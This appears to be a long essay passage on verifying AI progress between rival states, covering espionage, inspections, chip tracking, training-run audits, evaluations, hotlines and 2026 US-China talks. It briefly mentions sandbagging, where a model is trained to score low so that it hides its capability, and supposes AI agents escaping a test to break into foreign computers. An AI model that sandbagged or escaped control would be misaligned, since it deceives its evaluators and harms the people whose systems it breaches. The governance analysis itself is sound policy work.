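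A government can use what its spies learn to mislead rivals without lying. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", as Gordin recounts. Soviet spies had delivered the design, but the Soviet Union was almost two years from testing a bomb. Gordin explains that such claims suited Soviet leaders, who wanted to deter an American attack. After the test in August 1949, they kept quiet because they feared an attack before they could build up a stockpile.

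When a government finds a spy in one of its AI projects, it has to guess what the spy was there to do. Someone who can read a project's files may be able to damage them too, so an attempt to learn about the project's progress can look like preparation for sabotage. The danger would be greater under MAIM, because governments would rely on spying to decide when to carry out their threats. According to AI Frontiers, neither side is likely to accept the other's espionage for the sake of stability, and bungled spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation during the Cold War.

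The choice of target sometimes reveals a hacker's purpose. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that Chinese hackers inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies were preparing for sabotage in a future conflict, partly because those networks contained little worth spying on. The choice of an AI laboratory as a target would not reveal the purpose, because a rival would have good reason both to spy on it and to sabotage it.

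## What transparency could show and what it would give away

Governments spy on rival AI projects partly because they have no better way to check their progress. They could instead agree to inspect each other's projects. Inspectors could establish how far a project had got without taking its model, and the project's owner would know why they were there. But states have rarely given rivals this kind of access to their weapons programmes, even when it might have spared both sides an expensive arms race.

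### Inspections that help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can prove it is not cheating by giving inspectors enough access, but holds back because that access could also make it easier to attack. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman therefore find it incomplete to blame failures of arms control on the fear of secret cheating, as people often do.

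The earlier example of A and B shows how these requirements can conflict. If B is weak, fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, and peace saves the 20 that war would destroy. Suppose B could secretly try to build an AI system that would make fighting worth 80 to it. An attempt reduces B's payoff by 1 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so it raises B's expected payoff by 0.2 × 60 − 1 = 11. A can offer B up to 20 for not trying, and can withdraw the offer if B succeeds or A catches B trying. Under Coe and Vaynman's conditions, simplified by ignoring how long each side has to wait, B will keep the agreement if A would catch at least 44 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If 30 per cent of attempts succeeded, A would have to catch 79 per cent of the unsuccessful ones.

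If inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, B could let in as many as A needed, and an agreement would always be possible. But suppose A's spies alone would catch 20 per cent of unsuccessful attempts, and every further 10 percentage points of detection moves 2 points of the value of fighting from B to A. A then needs to catch 52 per cent, because B has more to gain by escaping its weaker position. B can safely allow up to 65 per cent. Beyond that, A would rather attack than offer B enough to keep the inspectors in. If every 10 points of detection moved 5 points instead of 2, A would need to catch 83 per cent while B could allow only 38, so no agreement would work.

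Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to persuade the United States that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them because they might expose British weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which each country could count with its own spies. Most Cold War arms agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

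The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This suggests that the trade-off is common, but other factors may also have helped prevent agreement in each case. For example, Iraq had hidden parts of its weapons programmes for years, so the United States would have been suspicious of it even if inspections had carried no military risk.

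### The "dead zone"

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, which creates a dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) begin *Dual Use Deception* with this dilemma. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because of two problems that make each other worse.

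The military and civilian uses of AI look almost the same. A program that plans deliveries for a supermarket may differ little from one that coordinates a swarm of drones, so a state can pass off military work as civilian. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to closely examine the algorithms, the training data and how the owner uses the system. But armies and businesses both depend on AI, so these inspections would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it needs distinctive plants that have few other uses.

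Vaynman and Volpe would therefore make military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on common standards, such as separate hardware for military systems or digital watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products and help with the cost of meeting the standards, or because companies that stayed out would lose access to valuable markets.

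The cartel would be more useful for judging what a rival is doing with AI than for judging how advanced its AI is. A watermark could show that a system was military, but the owner of a military system could leave it off. And a general-purpose model that could do most research by itself would worry other governments however it was labeled. The dead zone argument is also weaker for limits on very large training runs than for limits on particular uses, because an inspector checking whether a company has used 100,000 chips for three months does not need to know whether the resulting model will fly drones.

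In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons. They deliberately use pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

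### Declared data centres

Governments could begin by giving each other a list of their large data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. This would remove much of the guesswork about hardware. Cottier and Bye, for example, would not have had to guess which chips were inside Horinger.

Analysts can already check some of these claims with satellite images, since a site with cooling for 50 megawatts cannot be running 300 megawatts of chips. Inspectors on site could check the rest by sampling. If 5 per cent of the racks in a building did not match the declaration, inspectors who opened 60 racks at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

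The list would reveal little about a developer's methods, but a rival could use it to choose targets. Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that openness can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. He also mentions deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable, so that a rival knows it could respond if the infrastructure's owner became aggressive. Companies would have to accept that risk on their government's behalf, and many would refuse.

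The United States and China do not exchange declarations of their data centres. China's government, which already monitors computing power nationwide, could probably produce one sooner than the US government. Either government could declare its commercial data centres honestly and still leave out a secret one.

### Finding what nobody declared

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has a secret data centre, and carries out a search that has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 4 per cent. A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower it to under 2 per cent. The estimate never reaches zero, so a government that fears a catastrophic loss may stay worried however many times it searches.

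The search becomes harder if developers can divide a training run among many sites. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, as at Colossus, a run divided among a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would need only 1.5 megawatts per site, enough for 1,250 households.

A government could also compare the number of chips its rival has made or bought with the number it has declared. But if the rival has about 2 million chips and outsiders know the total only to within 20 per cent, it could leave 400,000 undeclared without anyone noticing, twice as many as Colossus contained in March 2025. Uncertainty about chip smuggling into China makes an error of this size quite possible.

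Governments now use spies to search for hidden sites, but a rival may mistake those spies for thieves or saboteurs. A treaty could reduce this danger by giving inspectors the right to visit a suspicious building at short notice. The visits could also expose whatever else was inside, such as a military programme unrelated to AI.

### Chips that report on themselves

Checking where chips are could help with the accounting. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

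Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in. More ambitious designs would have chips record how much work they had done and sign the record with a secret key. An inspector could then see whether a developer had used most of its chips for one very large job, without learning anything else about the job.

The buyer of such a chip has to trust that it reports only what the seller says it does. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down. Nvidia said they did not. The dispute shows that a feature meant to reassure one country can look like spying equipment or a weapon to another.

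Owners might also extract a chip's secret code and use it on a machine in a permitted place. American reporting features would not cover Chinese-made chips unless China added something similar. On ChinaTalk's middle estimate, chips from Chinese companies provided about a third of the country's computing power. The features also would not cover the millions of chips already in use unless their owners installed new software. For some years, chip tracking would therefore be better at detecting smuggling than at measuring how much computing power a rival had.

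### Checking what the chips computed

Records of time and electricity do not show whether a data centre was training a dangerous new model or running an old one for customers. In 2023 the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and publishes a cryptographic hash of each copy, so that it cannot later change the copy undetected. An inspector then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training run, starting each from a saved copy. If the developer has told the truth about its data and method, the result should match the next saved copy.

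An inspector can catch large lies by repeating a small part of the run. Suppose the developer divides its run into 1,000 stretches and falsifies 10 per cent of them. An inspector who repeated 29 stretches would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one false one, using about 3 per cent of the computing power of the original run. If only 2 per cent were false, the inspector would need to repeat about 150 for the same chance, using 15 per cent.

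Repeating the work requires the developer's weights, data and code, which it most wants to keep from a rival. Harack and colleagues suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides have checked from the chips upwards. The developer's files would go in, but only an agreed answer, such as whether the run broke a rule, would come out. They also suggest installing simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres, so that developers could not leave work out of their records.

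Neither the special data centre nor the monitoring devices exist at the necessary scale. Even once they do, developers could try to hide training on chips that nobody is monitoring. Two chips may also give slightly different answers to the same long calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and a developer could try to hide a change within those mismatches.

For these reasons, designers would use several methods together. A 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips themselves, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If a single flaw could defeat all three technical layers,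 they would count as one, and the chance of a miss would rise to about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested, and that governments could abuse them to concentrate power.

The verification layers that depend on people need the least new technology, but they work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in California who reports a secret training run can hire a lawyer and talk to journalists, while an engineer in China who reports one to a foreign inspector could go to prison. Silence from Chinese staff would therefore be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong than silence from American staff.

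### Tests by somebody both sides trust

The measures described so far deal with chips and calculations, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. An independent evaluator could run a developer's best internal model on new problems and give other governments only a summary, such as whether the model could carry out a research project without help. The UK AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models, but no evaluator has access to the strongest models of both the United States and China.

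A summary would give away little about how the model worked. But the evaluator would see much more, and a leak could reveal the model's weaknesses or questions it had answered unusually well. The evaluator would also become an attractive target for spies.

Good results on new problems are much harder to fake than bad ones. A developer can submit an old model and keep a better one secret, or train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. An evaluation can therefore prove that a rival is at least as advanced as it claims, but not that the rival has nothing better.

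Evaluators could make low scores more believable by combining them with checks on computing power. A mediocre score would be less surprising if inspectors had confirmed that the developer never used more than 5,000 chips for one job than if the developer had used 200,000.

### Hotlines and incident notices

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Both measures gave leaders a way to explain an alarming event before the other side reacted to it, and neither was meant to show how many weapons a country had.

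An AI hotline could let a government explain an accident that another country might mistake for an attack. For example, a company's AI agents might escape from a test and break into computers abroad. But a call could also reveal that the caller had agents capable of such a break-in and had lost control of them, so a government might hesitate to make it.

The victim would worry that the notice was false, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. The notice would be more convincing if it came before the victim detected the intrusion, or if it included instructions for stopping it, because a deliberate attacker would have to give up its advantage to send such a notice.

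A hotline is also no use if the other side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

### Progress that inspectors would miss

None of these measures directly shows how good a rival's algorithms are. Limits on computing power would also restrict capabilities less each year as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁶ calculations could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. To hold capabilities steady, a limit of 10²⁶ calculations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ over those two years.

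Someone who knew a model's test scores and how much computing power went into it could estimate how efficient the developer's methods were. This would remove one of the largest uncertainties about a rival. But if the rival had matched the best American model with a third of the computing power, American researchers would also learn that a much better method existed, just as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. A developer with an unusually good method would therefore have reason to withhold at least one of the two figures.

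Inspectors would also miss ideas that nobody had used yet. A small team might discover a better way to train models through experiments on a few hundred chips, far too few for any proposed agreement to cover. Outsiders would see nothing unusual until the team's employer used the idea in a large training run, perhaps a few months before the model was ready.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A country that is behind has little reason to reveal it, and a leader has little reason to help it catch up. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a pact that might change both sides' incentives, in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation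 Treaty, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and could expect help with civilian nuclear power in return.

The earlier race, in which theft raised the laggard's capability to 0.6 against the leader's 1.0, illustrates what such a pact might be worth. With the leader's safety level at 0.44 and enmity at 0.9, racing is worth 0.44 to the leader and 0.04 to the laggard. If the laggard instead drops out, and the leader takes every precaution and gives the laggard benefits worth 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 and the laggard 0.3. Both are much better off, and the risk of a disaster falls from 56 per cent to zero.

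But the laggard could take the benefits and race in secret. Against a leader that has chosen full safety, it could win with a safety level of almost 0.6, an outcome worth twice as much to it as keeping the pact. If the leader would return to racing on discovering the cheating, that threat would deter the laggard only if the chance of timely discovery were at least about 54 per cent. The leader would need better monitoring if it shared more useful knowledge. If it had also shared methods that raised the laggard's capability to 0.9, cheating would be worth almost 0.9, and the required chance of discovery would rise to 67 per cent.

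India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Harack and colleagues expect the same kind of misuse to remain the main obstacle to sharing AI knowledge and chips. They think states can already verify some agreements to share knowledge, such as knowledge about the risks of AI, but only if the sender can accept that the recipient might use that knowledge against it.

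Both sides also have to agree on who is ahead. A laggard that believes it is level with the leader will want more than 0.2 to drop out, and may want to be treated as the leader. The pact could help, because the leader would prove its lead by handing over knowledge the laggard lacks. Sharing in small steps would let the laggard see that proof before giving up much, and would limit the leader's loss if the laggard broke its promise.

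### Revealing a secret only if the other side commits itself

In some circumstances, those who hold private information can be expected to reveal it voluntarily. Suppose several developers can all prove how capable they are. The most capable one does so to get better terms. Rivals then assume that any silent developer is at most second best, so the second-best developer proves its capability too, then the third-best, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It stops if proving capability also reveals something else that the developer needs to protect.

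DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example based on Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model. A country can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also learn which of two places is its weak point. Its opponent can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not the countries go to war.

Suppose B has a weak point in one of two places, and A thinks each is equally likely. If A attacks the right place, it gains 8 and B loses 15, but if it attacks the wrong one, A loses 12. Without inspectors, A would lose 2 on average by guessing, so it attacks neither. If B is strong and lets inspectors in, A learns both B's strength and where the weak point is. A may then offer B 60 in a settlement and attack the weak point afterward, leaving B with 45. B can get 50 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out, and the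 two may go to war because A does not know how strong B is.

B can avoid this problem if it can make its disclosure depend on A's commitments. B would promise to reveal everything, but only if A had irrevocably committed to the 60–40 division and to not exploiting the weak point. A would commit to both, provided that B revealed its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if players can make commitments of this kind, they can reach any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could get if the others were punishing it. That includes outcomes with no wasteful conflict.

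Two such promises could leave each side waiting forever for the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with computer programs that act for the players and can simulate each other. Each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking what the other would do, and otherwise cooperates only if the other would, so the chain of simulations always ends. A cheat can gain only a little from the unconditional cooperation. If the chance is 1 per cent and the best possible result is worth 100, cheating can gain at most about 2.

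They acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system is transparent enough, or can bind itself firmly enough, to do this. A government would have to prove that the program controlled its decisions, and its rival might read the secret from the program before promising anything. One of their suggestions is to put copies of both sides' AI systems in a sealed computer, where they could examine each other and report only their decisions. The computer would delete everything if a copy tried to take out a secret its owner had not agreed to share. This resembles the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, so work on verification might eventually make conditional disclosure more practical.

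Governments can already use the cruder method of exchanging declarations simultaneously and in small instalments. This protects each side from revealing much and getting nothing back, but it doesn't stop a rival from using the information later.

### Which mistakes each measure would correct

| Measure | Effect on an overestimate | Effect on an underestimate | Would it tell rivals that they are close? |
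|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres, with checks | Shows that known sites are smaller than feared | Shows that known sites are larger than expected | Only in computing power |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Makes a secret programme seem less likely | May find a programme others missed | No |
| Chip tracking | Accounts for chips that seemed to be missing | May find chips nobody had counted | Only in computing power |
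| Repeating parts of training runs | Shows that a suspicious run was harmless | Shows that a run was larger than it seemed | Partly |
| Independent evaluations | Weak, because a rival can hide its ability | Strong, because ability is hard to fake | Yes |
| Hotlines and incident notices | May explain a false alarm | May reveal an unexpected ability | Rarely |

Checks on physical equipment would have helped most with the overestimates described earlier. Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap, and inspectors in Germany in 1943 would have found no factories that could produce material for a bomb. Such checks would be just as persuasive for AI only if a dangerous system needed a very large amount of computing power.

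Underestimates have had more varied causes. Tracking materials such as the calcium from Bitterfeld could have corrected the American forecast of the first Soviet bomb. Better counts of DeepSeek's chips might have made observers underestimate the company even more, by confirming that it had less hardware than its American competitors. An evaluation of R1 a few weeks before its release would have been far more useful.

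Evaluations are also the most likely to show close rivals that they are close, which can make them cut back on safety. An evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting only whether the leader was more than a year ahead. If it was, the leader would have room to slow down. If not, both sides would know that the gap was under a year, but not whether it was ten months or two weeks.

Chip records and repeated training runs can show whether a rival has slowed down without revealing how good its models are. Companies trying to keep to a safe pace together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work, may benefit more from a reliable record of how heavily a rival is using its chips than from an exact measure of its progress.

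### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably recognize this, which gives them a reason to say little.

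China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of wider trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term.

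The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each side could decide that its own accident was too small to report and then treat the other's silence about a similar one as concealment.

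After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a promise is very hard to verify, because an inspector would need access to each country's command systems, and either country could remove the human step by changing the software. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of military AI rules of this kind, even after five years of work.

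In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. This may slow Chinese developers, but it could also make them harder to observe. American officials could require a cloud company to report how much computing power its Chinese customers used, but they can't require this of a data centre in China that runs on Huawei's chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build up its own industry.

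The exchange of testing methods may be the most useful part of the agreement for preventing miscalculation. It would not require either side to reveal a model or a score. But if American and Chinese evaluators used the same tests in the same way, each government could more easily interpret the results the other published, and a later agreement on independent evaluations could build on those shared tests. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions on AI because he wanted to keep the American lead. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
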